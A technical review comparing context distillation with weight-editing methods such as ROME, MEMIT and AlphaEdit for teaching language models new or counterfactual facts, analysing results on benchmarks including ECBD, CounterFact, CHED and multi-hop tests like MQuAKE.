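On GPT-Neo, fine-tuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's sentences had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but lowered specificity by 5.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for distillation. Distillation therefore has a better balance between learning and damage on this benchmark, but no clear lead in learning. Since more than half of the answers are in the definitions, methods that teach a model to repeat the definition can do well on the benchmark.

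### ECBD: more than half of the gain

On ECBD the differences are much clearer. Padmanabhan and colleagues report these perplexities:

| Method | GPT-Neo | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 31.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and transfer set | 28.9 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| MEND | 35.2 | not tested | not tested |
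| MEMIT | not tested | 32.6 | not tested |
| Distillation, own transfer set | 26.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, transfer set by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 24.0 | 7.2 |

GPT-Neo improved by 9.1 points with the definition in its prompt. Distillation with GPT-3.5's sentences achieved 5.7 of those points, or 63%, compared with 6.1 of 8.9 on GPT-2 XL and 0.8 of 1.4, or 57%, on LLaMA 2. Distillation outperformed fine-tuning on the definition by a statistically significant margin. Fine-tuning made LLaMA 2 slightly worse, MEMIT barely changed GPT-2 XL, and MEND harmed GPT-Neo.

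ROME is missing from the table because Onoe and colleagues had found that it raised perplexity above 100 on their version of ECBD. They left the exact numbers out of their main results because these definitions don't fit the format ROME needs.

According to the paper, LLaMA 2's training text ends in August 2022, so it may cover some of the 2022 entities. That would leave less for any method to teach the model. GPT-2 XL's training text ends in 2017 and GPT-Neo's in early 2020, so their results are better evidence about new entities than LLaMA 2's.

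The two benchmarks also needed very different training settings. On GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was more than 100 times higher for Entity Inferences than for ECBD. The higher rate probably contributed to the greater loss of specificity on Entity Inferences. The researchers used a separate set of test sentences to choose their settings, but someone adding a few facts to a model may not have such a set.

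### Knowledge of the entity or of Wikipedia?

ECBD consists of Wikipedia sentences, so a student could improve simply by becoming better at predicting Wikipedia. After distillation with GPT-3.5's sentences, GPT-Neo did improve slightly in this way, but its perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia sentences fell only from 26.1 to 25.6, compared with a drop of 5.7 points on sentences about the new entity. Fine-tuning on the transfer set should also have taught the model this kind of text, and it did no better than fine-tuning on the definition alone.

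Padmanabhan and colleagues then replaced parts of the training material with material from other entities. These are GPT-Neo's perplexities on sentences about the intended entity:

| Definition | Transfer set | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| another entity's | correct | 33.6 | +2.6 |
| correct | random sentences from other entities' sets | 28.9 | −2.1 |
| correct | the same, with the entity's name in front | 26.7 | −4.3 |
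| correct | correct | 25.3 | −5.7 |

The first row is strong evidence against the Wikipedia explanation. The student trained on the same sentences as in the last row, and only the teacher's definition was different. If the student had mainly been learning the style of the sentences, it should still have improved, but it got worse. The experiment does not rule out some benefit from the style, because the wrong definition may have outweighed it.

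The third row is more surprising. Here a training example might consist of "NewJeans" followed by a sentence about a wildfire, yet the student still achieved three quarters of the full gain. The teacher makes predictions at each position in the sentence, and those predictions reflect the definition even if the sentence is nonsense. For example, the teacher's probabilities for the words after "NewJeans" still reflect that the name refers to a girl group.

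Without the name, the gain fell to 2.1 points, so linking the teacher's predictions to the name matters. The paper describes this result as better than fine-tuning, but it reports a gain of 2.5 points from fine-tuning on the definition. It is odd that some of the gain remains, because the student sees nothing that identifies the entity. The change probably affected other subjects too, since perplexity on unrelated sentences rose by 0.5 points.

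These tests don't show whether the student learns about the particular entity or only its category. A model that has learned that the Mosquito Fire is a wildfire in California can guess a lot about it without knowing anything that sets it apart from other Californian wildfires. The researchers chose the wrong definitions at random, so most of the definitions would have described a different kind of thing. Distilling the definition of another wildfire under the Mosquito Fire's name would be a better test. If the student improved as much as with the correct definition, it would mostly have learned the category.

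Distillation can also help with entities that a model already knows. On sentences about well-known entities such as SpaceX and Eminem, GPT-Neo's perplexity fell from 37.0 to 36.6 after fine-tuning on the definition, to 34.5 after distillation, and to 31.7 with the definition in the prompt. The model had probably seen all these definitions, or something like them, in training. Distillation may therefore help partly by making existing knowledge easier to use, which could also happen with a new entity once the student knows what kind of thing it is.

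### What GPT-3.5 contributed

GPT-3.5 is a much stronger model than the students, so its sentences might contain facts that the definition doesn't. For example, one of its continuations calls NewJeans a "five-member" group. This can't have mattered much for ECBD, because GPT-3.5's training text ends in June 2021, before any of the 2022 entities appeared. Students that wrote their own transfer sets also achieved most of the gain: 5.0 points instead of 5.7 on GPT-Neo, and 5.3 instead of 6.1 on GPT-2 XL.

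Results on Entity Inferences are harder to interpret, because it includes shows and disasters from 2020 and 2021 that GPT-3.5 may have known about. GPT-2 XL answered 12 more of the 170 questions correctly with GPT-3.5's sentences than with its own. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that extra information from GPT-3.5 may explain why distillation sometimes did better than putting the definition in the prompt.

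But the loss doesn't directly teach the student that information. At the word "five", the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which are based only on the definition and the preceding words, neither of which gives the number of members. Fine-tuning on the same sentence would train the student to predict "five". GPT-Neo also did slightly better after distillation with sentences it had generated itself than with the definition in its prompt (105 correct answers against 102), so a student can match or exceed the prompted model without GPT-3.5.

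The quality of the sentences is a more likely explanation. In GPT-3.5's continuations, 56.4% of the tokens also appear in the definition, compared with 34.8% in GPT-2 XL's. GPT-2 XL often went off topic. For example, one of its continuations for Intel Arc, a brand of graphics processors, describes a company that two engineers started in 1999. Sentences that stay close to the definition contain more tokens for which the teacher's and student's predictions differ, so the student learns more from each one.

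Using different continuations also helps. In a separate test with ten updates per entity, repeating one continuation ten times gave a perplexity of 25.3, while ten different continuations gave 23.5. Two different continuations gave most of this gain, and more than five added little.

The student also got better at predicting the definition itself, although it never trained on that sentence. The overlap in wording may explain this. Fine-tuning soon made the definition almost perfectly predictable, but further training stopped improving predictions of other sentences about the entity. Distillation kept improving predictions of both the definition and the other sentences.

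### Many entities at once

The main experiments used a fresh copy of the model for each entity, but a useful method has to put many facts into the same weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore pooled the definitions and transfer sets of 10 to 150 entities, shuffled them and distilled them into one student. Distillation worked across this range, but MEMIT, their comparison method, raised perplexity with more than 25 entities.

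The number of facts is probably not the main reason MEMIT failed, because Meng and colleagues had used it to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, though that is a larger model. Those facts were already triples, whereas the definitions here had to be forced into that form. Distillation did harm predictions about other entities in GPT-Neo, though not in GPT-2 XL.

A hundred and fifty entities is still very few compared with what changes in the world in a year. The experiments also used only one-sentence English definitions and models of at most 7 billion weights that had not been instruction-trained. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* later tried the method on whole documents and four instruction-trained models, with uneven gains.

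On ECBD, putting the right definition in the prompt remained more effective than distilling it. But putting a random entity's definition in the prompt raised GPT-Neo's perplexity from 31.0 to 42.9, while distilling a random definition raised it only to 33.6. Padmanabhan and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of changing the weights. However, a wrong definition in the weights affects every later question about that entity, whereas a search system that retrieves the wrong definition affects only one answer.

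### Why definitions don't fit into triples

The definition of the 2022 Mosquito Fire describes it as a large fire that burned in two California counties and was the state's largest wildfire of the year. The researchers had to turn each definition into a triple before they could use ROME or MEMIT, and a triple can hold only one of these facts.

The results were sometimes absurd. Onoe and colleagues' format for ROME allowed only one word as the subject, so for Hurricane Nana, which caused damage across Belize, the subject became "Hurricane" and the object "Belize". Since ROME takes its key from the end of the subject, this edit would push the model toward "Belize" for other hurricanes too. For the 2020 UEFA Super Cup, a football match, the subject became "UEFA" and the object "was the", which contains no information about the match.

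Onoe and colleagues suggest that ROME also has trouble when neither the subject nor the object of an edit is familiar to the model. They used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Steve Jobs runs a company called State Powers, and the model then wrote about his work in energy. When they made an unknown man, Lawrence Palmer, the head of Apple, the model credited him with designing the Macintosh. But when they made Palmer the head of State Powers, it described him as a television actor. These are single samples of text, but the explanation is plausible because the model has many associations with Apple, while for State Powers it has only the hints in the name.

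In distillation, the teacher processes the whole definition, so nobody has to divide the sentence up. The teacher's probabilities reflect the location, the date and the kind of event together, along with whatever it can infer from them. These inferences include expectations that would be awkward to write as triples, such as that a horror series frightens people or that smoke from a wildfire makes the air unhealthy. However, the student can learn only the inferences that the teacher makes and that appear in the transfer set.

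The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEMIT. Someone could split each definition into several triples and edit them together, but neither paper tried this. The experiments show that distillation makes better use of a definition as it stands, but not that it would still do better if MEMIT were given the same information as triples. On CounterFact, where every new fact is already a triple, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ROME taught the edited statement more reliably than distillation did.

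## CounterFact: distillation and ROME on the same false facts

Three groups have tried distillation on CounterFact, using 34, 150 and 10,000 facts. ROME or MEMIT did well on the new facts themselves in all three tests. The effects on other facts are harder to compare because the groups measured them under different conditions.

### What a CounterFact record contains

Each CounterFact record has one false statement and several sets of prompts. In one record, the false statement is that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English.

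| Prompts | Number | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | 1 | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Paraphrases | 2 | Danielle Darrieux, a native | English |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | The native language of Montesquieu is | French, as before |
| Attribute | 10 | The mother tongue of Douglas Adams is | English, as before |
| Generation | 10 | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is | free text |

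The main scores come from the first three rows and compare only the probabilities of "English" and "French".

Researchers usually combine efficacy $E$, paraphrase score $P$ and specificity $S$ into their harmonic mean, $3/(1/E+1/P+1/S)$, which is low if any of the three is low. Scores of 100, 100 and 10 have a plain average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25.

### Thirty-four facts and an unreliable teacher

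In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used distillation mainly to teach models instructions and step-by-step arithmetic. In an appendix, a year before Padmanabhan and colleagues' work, they also distilled false facts into TK-Instruct, a model with 11 billion weights trained to follow instructions. They picked one CounterFact fact at random for each of 34 relations.

The teacher's prompt was much longer than a single sentence. It stated the new fact, told the model not to change unrelated facts, and gave an example of a paraphrase, a neighbourhood and an attribute prompt. With each example came an explanation of why the new fact did or did not apply. TK-Instruct itself wrote the inputs for the transfer set. These are the percentages of prompts passed:

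| Model | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| TK-Instruct, no new fact | 34 | 80 |
| Teacher | 73 | 58 |
| Student | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-3 with the teacher's prompt | 65 | 75 |
| MEND | 65 | 38 |
| ROME | 89 | 74 |

ROME did better than the student on both measures, but Snell and colleagues stress that the methods are not directly comparable, because distillation used much more computation. By default, they trained on 4,096 examples for each distillation, on 32 specialised processor cores, while ROME needs only seconds per fact, which makes its lead more impressive. Snell and colleagues also don't name the model used for the ROME and MEND scores, so differences between models may account for part of the gap.

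The student's low neighbourhood score came from its teacher. Adding the prompt to TK-Instruct lowered this score from 80% to 58%, even though the prompt included an instruction to leave other facts unchanged. Distillation cannot correct such a mistake. If the teacher places the Louvre in Rome after being told that the Eiffel Tower is there, the loss trains the student to do the same.

The student then scored another 10 points below the teacher on neighbourhood prompts and 6 points above it on paraphrases. Both changes would be expected if the student gave the new answer too readily to any similar prompt. The gain on paraphrases is also small, about four prompts, given two paraphrases per fact.

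Snell and colleagues expected a more capable teacher to solve most of the problem. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 scored 75% on neighbourhood prompts, but they could not distil it through OpenAI's interface. GPT-3 also scored lower than TK-Instruct on paraphrases, so a student trained on its answers might have learned the edit itself less well.

### One hundred and fifty facts and a stricter test

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared distillation with ROME on 150 CounterFact facts, using GPT-2 XL. They measured specificity with a stricter test that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed in 2023, which puts the edited statement before the neighbourhood prompt. For example, the prompt "The Louvre is in" becomes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", and the model should still prefer "Paris".

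In the table below, the last column is a plain average, which the paper doesn't report.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Stricter specificity | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 26.6 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 25.8 | 67.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 | 69.7 |
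| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

ROME taught the model every edited statement, while distillation failed on about one in five. The paper gives no efficacy or paraphrase scores for a model with the new fact in its prompt, so the cause of these failures is unclear. The teacher may have still favored the true answer despite the false one in its prompt, or the student may not have learned what the teacher predicted.

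Even the unedited model passed the stricter test only 53.7% of the time, because the word "Rome" had just appeared. The test puts the new fact in front of the question, which is also how in-context editing works, so 53.7% is the specificity of in-context editing with one plain sentence. Every method that changed the weights scored lower.

ROME fell to 13.8%, probably because the test puts the tower's name into the prompt. An ordinary neighbourhood prompt gives the edited layer only the key for the Louvre, which should be fairly unlike the tower's. The stricter prompt also gives it the tower's key, so the layer adds the full change that leads to "Rome". Attention can then carry this signal to the end of the sentence about the Louvre. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The problem is realistic, since many texts mention the tower and the Louvre together.

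Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new statement but limits how far any single weight may move. The model learned nearly every statement as written but often failed when the wording changed. Constrained fine-tuning still had the best overall score because it did the least damage to other facts, and the overall score is a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. With a specificity of 13.8%, ROME could not have scored above 32.4 even if it had handled every paraphrase correctly. On a plain average, ROME comes first and distillation last among the four methods. The ranking depends on how much a user cares about rewordings compared with damage to other facts.

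Distillation harmed specificity here, though it had done little harm on ECBD. This is plausibly because the new facts were blatantly false, as Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect, but the tests also differed. On ECBD, they measured specificity on unrelated sentences without putting the new definition in front. Running CounterFact's stricter test after distilling true definitions could separate the two explanations.

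### Ten thousand facts and two teachers

*DistillMIKE* (Qiao, Liu and Na, 2024) used two teachers to try to avoid the damage to other facts. It started from IKE, an in-context method that puts the new fact and a series of worked examples in the prompt. A worked example states some other new fact and then correctly answers a rewording of it.

To handle 10,000 edits, Qiao and colleagues use a system called MIKE, which stores the edits in a list and searches it for the subject of each question. If the subject is on the list, the model receives the matching fact and 12 worked examples. Otherwise it receives only the question. Including the 12 examples raised MIKE's overall score on CounterFact only slightly, from 89.73 to 90.87.

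DistillMIKE trains a student to imitate the system without the list or the prompt. Let $I$ be the training questions that match an edit and $O$ those that don't. If $d_q$ is the fact and examples for question $q$, $P$ the probabilities of the unedited model and $P_s$ those of the student, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{q\in I} D_{KL}\big(P[\,\cdot\mid d_q,q]\,\|\,P_s[\,\cdot\mid q]\big)+\sum_{q\in O} D_{KL}\big(P[\,\cdot\mid q]\,\|\,P_s[\,\cdot\mid q]\big)$$

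(The paper's expansion of this loss has the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would reverse its sign.) The first sum trains the student on the new facts. The second trains it to answer other questions as the unedited model does, which the one-teacher methods don't do. For a question about the Louvre, the student learns to match the answer of a model that hasn't been given the sentence about the tower.

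The student does not start as an ordinary copy of GPT-J. Qiao and colleagues first use MEMIT to write all 10,000 facts into its weights. They then train it with LoRA, which leaves the existing weight matrices fixed and adds to each chosen matrix a trainable product of two much thinner ones. These are their CounterFact percentages for GPT-J:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
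|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.66 | 15.06 | 83.97 | 20.47 |
| MEMIT, the student's starting point | 99.10 | 88.33 | 73.59 | 85.71 |
| MIKE | 99.48 | 98.99 | 77.76 | 90.87 |
| Student, first sum only | 99.25 | 98.45 | 72.91 | 88.37 |
| Student, both sums | 97.10 | 95.36 | 78.61 | 89.53 |

The student nearly matched MIKE and ran faster. It took 0.13 seconds per question, about the same as unedited GPT-J, while MIKE took 0.36 seconds. On GPT-NeoX, the student's overall score was 87.43, compared with 82.00 for MEMIT. The second teacher raised specificity by 5.7 points, although efficacy and the paraphrase score fell by 2 to 3 points.

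But we can learn little from these results about how well distillation teaches a fact, because MEMIT had already taught the model 99.10% of the edited statements. The full distillation lowered that figure, but it raised the paraphrase score by 7.0 points and the specificity score by 5.0 points.

The starting model also affected how much training damaged other facts. When Qiao and colleagues trained an unedited GPT-J with the first sum alone, specificity fell from 83.97% to 51.48%. When they started from a model with 6,000 MEMIT edits, it fell from 78.29% to 55.49%, and when they started from one with all 10,000, it barely changed. This is probably because a student that already has all the facts needs only small adjustments to match its teacher. They don't report results for training the unedited model with both sums, which would be the fairest comparison between distillation and MEMIT.

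Qiao and colleagues also describe training the student on all the in-scope prompts for the edits they tested, including the paraphrases. The student's paraphrase score of 95.36% is therefore largely a score on questions it was trained on, while MEMIT never received the paraphrases. A better test would train the student on one of the two paraphrases in each record and score it on the other.

The overlap is smaller for specificity, since Qiao and colleagues trained the student on two of the ten neighbourhood prompts for each edit. If the student matched the unedited model on those two prompts, they would account for about 2.1 points of the 5.0-point gain over MEMIT, and the rest would have to come from prompts it hadn't trained on. Qiao and colleagues see the gain as evidence of generalization, but also note that the neighbours of one edit are usually similar. On zsRE, which has only one unrelated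 question for each edit, they trained on that question too.

Choosing the teacher by subject works well on CounterFact because its neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects, but it would work badly on many RippleEdits questions. A question about which city the restaurant Le Jules Verne is in doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the search would find no edit, and the unedited model would act as teacher and answer "Paris". Training on such questions would teach the student not to apply the new fact. Qiao and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work.

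### What the scores miss

CounterFact scores a model by comparing two answers, so a model ruined by editing can still get a respectable score. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-J scored 49.36% for efficacy, 49.51% for paraphrases and 50.92% for specificity after 10,000 ROME edits, about what random guessing would give. Its overall score of 49.92 was more than twice that of the unedited model, which fails the efficacy and paraphrase tests because it still assigns higher probability to the true answers.

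Other tests give the model part of the answer. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, reviewed how researchers had originally tested twelve editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For eleven of them, they list no test in which the model had to build on its own earlier words. The usual alternative, called teacher forcing, supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each next one. (The name has nothing to do with the teacher in distillation.)

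Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Illinois Institute of Technology", but the model would begin with "University". Under teacher forcing, the test inserts "Illinois" anyway and has the model predict the next word. After "Illinois Institute of", almost any model will predict "Technology". If each word counts separately, the model could score three out of four for an answer it would not have given. When the researchers made models write their own answers, methods that change weights did poorly, and a simple system that searched for the relevant fact and put it in the prompt did better in every setting.

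An edit can also fail because of text that comes before the question. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built CHED, a benchmark based on 21,782 CounterFact facts, to test this. For each fact, they took related words from Wikidata and had GPT-4o mini write a short sentence around each one. If an edit turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the preceding sentence might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Other sentences mention Jordan, basketball or soccer directly.

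Park and colleagues let the model write up to 50 tokens and counted a success only if the text contained the new answer and not the old one. These are their percentages after 1,000 edits to an instruction-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion weights:

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Mentions the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Mentions the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
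| Mentions the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Has a word related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |

Adding one sentence that mentioned the old answer roughly halved MEMIT's success rate, and even a word related to the old answer lowered it by 18 points. The sentence's content seems to matter more than its presence, because random sentences did much less harm in a separate experiment with shorter answers. In that experiment, when the added sentence came from the user in a chat, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time with a distracting sentence and 87.4% with a random one.

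The rule for success may exaggerate the problem because it counts some consistent answers as failures. After an edit that changed the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch, the model wrote "Dutch" and added that he understood French and German well, which counts as a failure. With a limit of 10 tokens, MEMIT's success rate after words related to the old answer rose from 72.7% to 86.5%, so in many failures the old answer probably appeared only later in the text.

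Scores can differ greatly between the two kinds of test. Qiao and colleagues compared probabilities and found an efficacy of 99.98% for IKE, but Park and colleagues report a success rate of at most 1% for it under their rule. The experiments also used different models, so the rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, makes MEMIT's edits more robust. It replaces MEMIT's random openings with sentences that mention the subject, the old answer or the new one, and it penalises differences in the model's internal vectors across these sentences. When the prompt followed words related to the old answer, CoRE's success rate was 10 points higher than MEMIT's, with almost no change in specificity.

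Park and colleagues tested neither ROME nor a distilled model. Distillation might be less sensitive to preceding text if its transfer set were varied enough for the student to learn the fact in many contexts. But in Padmanabhan and colleagues' transfer sets, many continuations begin with the entity's name, so the student gets little practice at recalling the fact after other text. Adding distracting sentences before the name, as CoRE does, would be an easy change to try.

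## Distilling multi-step reasoning about a new fact

The distillation experiments described so far trained students on continuations of a definition or on questions close to the edited statement. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on questions that take several steps to answer. These students used new facts in multi-hop questions far more often than models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. But the training questions were much like the test questions, so the scores may not measure propagation.

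### Stories, questions and answers

One of the new facts is that Eleanor Sterling, an invented politician, is the British prime minister. Gemini 3, a Google model, wrote a news article about her appointment, which Gao and colleagues call a background story. It also wrote a short biography that connects her to real places and institutions, such as York, where she was born, and BP, where she once worked.

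The model that will learn the fact then writes questions that combine it with things the model already knows. One is "Who leads the country where the playwright William Shakespeare was born?" Another is about the currency of the country that Eleanor Sterling leads. An automatic filter removes questions that don't need the new fact, leaving about 55 training questions for a fact like this one.

The teacher answers each question with the story and biography in its prompt. The student usually sees only the question, and training minimises

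$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

where $c$ is the story (with any biography), $q$ the question and $r$ the teacher's response. This is off-policy distillation, because the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In a tenth of the examples, the student sees the story too. Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of response, one with only the final answer and one that also included the teacher's written reasoning.

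They tested the method on Qwen3-32B, which normally reasons in writing before it answers, and on Llama 3.1 70B. They trained LoRA weights in all the linear layers, whereas ROME edits only one. For the facts about officials and companies, training averaged 0.6 GPU hours per fact on Qwen3 and 1.1 on Llama.

### Three tests and two controls

The first test, FictBio, has 38 new facts about heads of state and government, company chiefs and headquarters. Gao and colleagues adapted it from a part of MQuAKE that covers realistic changes, replacing the real people with fictional ones. FictBio has 1,080 multi-hop questions that need one new fact and 32 handwritten questions that need two or three.

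MQuAKE-CF uses 341 false facts, such as Martin Luther King being a citizen of Vietnam, and each of its 756 questions requires one to four of them. ReCoE has 3,263 new facts, and its questions require the model to compare, count, sort or otherwise combine pieces of information. The researchers removed multi-hop questions that the unedited models couldn't answer with the old facts, then tested every method on the same questions.

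Two controls help separate the possible causes of success. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to give the new answer to dozens of rewordings of the direct question, such as "Who currently serves as the UK's head of government?" Single-hop distillation uses the same questions, but the student learns from a teacher that has the story in its prompt. Multi-hop distillation differs from single-hop distillation only in the questions it uses.

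### Qi et al.'s distillation method

Gao and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier form of context distillation. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, were concerned that a teacher might not believe its prompt. If the teacher reads that Donald Trump is president and still answers "Joe Biden", pure distillation will train the student to say the same. They therefore added ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer, $x^*$:

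$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(x^* \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_s}(\cdot \mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a text that states the new fact, and $\theta_s$ are the model's weights at the start of training step $s$. The teacher therefore changes as the student learns, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues' teacher kept its original weights. As fine-tuning makes the student more likely to give the right answer, the teacher should become more likely to give it too.

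In practice, Qi and colleagues don't compute the divergence directly. They give the model the fact, the question and the answer, let it continue writing, and then train it on the answer and the continuation without the fact. This works because, for text $x$ that the teacher writes with probabilities $p$ and a student with probabilities $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big] = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

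The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the student's weights, so fine-tuning on the teacher's text pushes the student in the same direction, on average, as matching the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the text is noisier because each sample contains only one of the words the teacher might have chosen at each position.

The fact has to be in the prompt when the model writes the continuation. Qi and colleagues prove that if the model continues from the question and answer alone, training on that continuation adds nothing to training on the answer, because teacher and student then have the same probabilities.

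Gao and colleagues' version of this method may have done worse than the original would have. They varied the wording of the facts and stories in the teacher's prompt, which the student never sees, but they don't mention rewording the question. They also seem to have sampled all the continuations before training, in which case the teacher didn't change along with the student. On MQuAKE-CF, a Qwen3 model trained this way answered only 46.8% of reworded direct questions, compared with 100% after plain fine-tuning.

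### Results when the model answers immediately

The table shows Qwen3's percentage scores on multi-hop questions when it gave only a final answer. The second column covers the same FictBio questions in new forms, and the third covers the 32 questions that need several new facts.

| Method | FictBio | New forms | Several new facts | MQuAKE-CF | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 25.1 |
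| MEMIT | 3.6 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 4.2 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| Qi et al.'s distillation method | 68.7 | 69.5 | 29.2 | 18.0 | 53.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.5 | 80.2 | 36.5 | 23.7 | 28.8 |
| Single-hop distillation | 88.7 | 85.3 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| Multi-hop distillation | 93.8 | 94.1 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 78.9 |

On FictBio, multi-hop distillation scored about 90 points higher than AlphaEdit, but plain fine-tuning scored 82 points higher than AlphaEdit without distillation. Any method that trained all the layers on many wordings of the fact might therefore have closed most of the gap.

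The other tests show larger benefits from distillation. The next table gives the points gained by switching from plain fine-tuning to single-hop distillation, and then from direct questions to multi-hop ones.

| Test | Qwen3: distillation | Qwen3: multi-hop questions | Llama 3.1: distillation | Llama 3.1: multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FictBio | 2.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Several new facts | 26.0 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
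| MQuAKE-CF | 12.3 | 53.0 | 27.7 | 32.2 |
| ReCoE | 36.7 | 13.4 | 35.3 | 12.9 |

Both changes helped in every case. On ReCoE, most of the gain came from having a teacher, while on MQuAKE-CF most of it came from the questions, at least for Qwen3. On the questions that need several new facts, which change helped more depends on the model. There are only 32 of these questions, so Qwen3's gain of 9.4 points is three questions.

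Distillation also did less damage than plain fine-tuning to the models' recall of facts that hadn't changed. Llama correctly answered 97.1% of questions about these facts before training and 94.8% after multi-hop distillation on FictBio, but just 20.1% after plain fine-tuning. Qwen3's score after fine-tuning was much higher on FictBio, at 88.4%, but fell to 52.7% on MQuAKE-CF, compared with 83.3% after multi-hop distillation. Gao and colleagues also distilled the MQuAKE-CF facts into Qwen3 in five successive batches. After the last batch, it still correctly answered 87.2% of the multi-hop questions about earlier ones.

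### Did the editors get a fair test?

Gao and colleagues used validation data to choose settings for the trained methods. They ran ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit with AlphaEdit's published code, and don't describe tuning them for Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 or choosing which layers to edit. Those settings could matter, because Suresh and Hariharan had found that AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent on newer model families. ROME is also designed to edit one fact at a time, and Gao and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to a whole batch.

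On Qwen3, all three editors scored above 90% on FictBio's direct questions, so the model did learn to state the new facts. On reworded questions, ROME scored only 37.7% and AlphaEdit 63.2%. Better settings might raise these scores and some of the multi-hop scores, but poor settings probably don't fully explain why AlphaEdit scored 63.2% on reworded questions and only 4.3% on multi-hop questions.

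The position of the new fact in the question is a more likely explanation. In every ordinary FictBio question the paper prints, the new fact comes last, and its object is the answer. For example, one question asks for the head of state of the country to which Toomas Hendrik Ilves belongs. The model must first get from Ilves to Estonia, then look up the new president, Marek Lepp. Edits to early layers rarely work on such questions. He et al. measured a score of 3.9% on GPT-J, which is close to the scores here.

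Scores on the questions in new forms suggest that the edited models kept their old answers. Gao and colleagues randomly turned each question into a rewording, a sentence with a blank, a true-or-false question or a multiple-choice question. If the four forms were equally common, guessing on only the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions would give an overall score of about 19%. The model edited with ROME scored 2.7%, so it was probably choosing the former leader with confidence.

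The methods also received very different amounts of material. According to the paper, plain fine-tuning on FictBio used more than fifty examples per fact and the distillation methods used over a hundred, while an editor works from the fact alone. This difference can matter a lot, since MEMIT did far better in Huang and colleagues' experiments on RippleEdits when it received the related facts as additional edits. Gao and colleagues could have turned their training questions into edits for MEMIT in the same way. The editors didn't always come last, however. On MQuAKE-CF with Llama, AlphaEdit scored 29.2%, ahead of plain fine-tuning at 24.9% and Qi et al.'s distillation method at 18.5%.

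### Propagation or practice?

Suppose one of the training questions about the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome asks which river flows past the tower, and the answer given is "Tiber". A later test question about the river would mostly measure whether the student had learned that answer, so the inference is a practised one. Propagation requires the student to reach a conclusion that its training didn't spell out.

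Many of Gao and colleagues' test questions fall between the two. In FictBio, the student is trained on questions such as who leads the country where Shakespeare was born, or who leads the singer Adele's home country. It is then tested on the same question about someone else. The student can't just recall an answer, because it has to identify the new person's country. But it has been trained on the remaining step, from Britain to Eleanor Sterling, dozens of times. Asking who takes questions in the House of Commons on Wednesdays would be a better test, since it concerns a different consequence of holding the office.

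The overlap is probably more important on MQuAKE-CF, where training on multi-hop questions raised Qwen3's score by 53 points. For the false fact that Martin Luther King was a citizen of Vietnam, the training questions ask for his country's capital, currency and official language. One printed test question asks for the official language of the *Naruto* author's country. If the test questions cover the same relations as the training questions, part of the gain comes from practice with those relations. Gao and colleagues report no check for such overlap.

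Multi-hop distillation scored 94.1% on the new question forms, slightly more than on the originals, so the student wasn't relying on a particular wording. The result is still inconclusive because a fill-in-the-blank question requires the same steps as the original and usually has the same answer.

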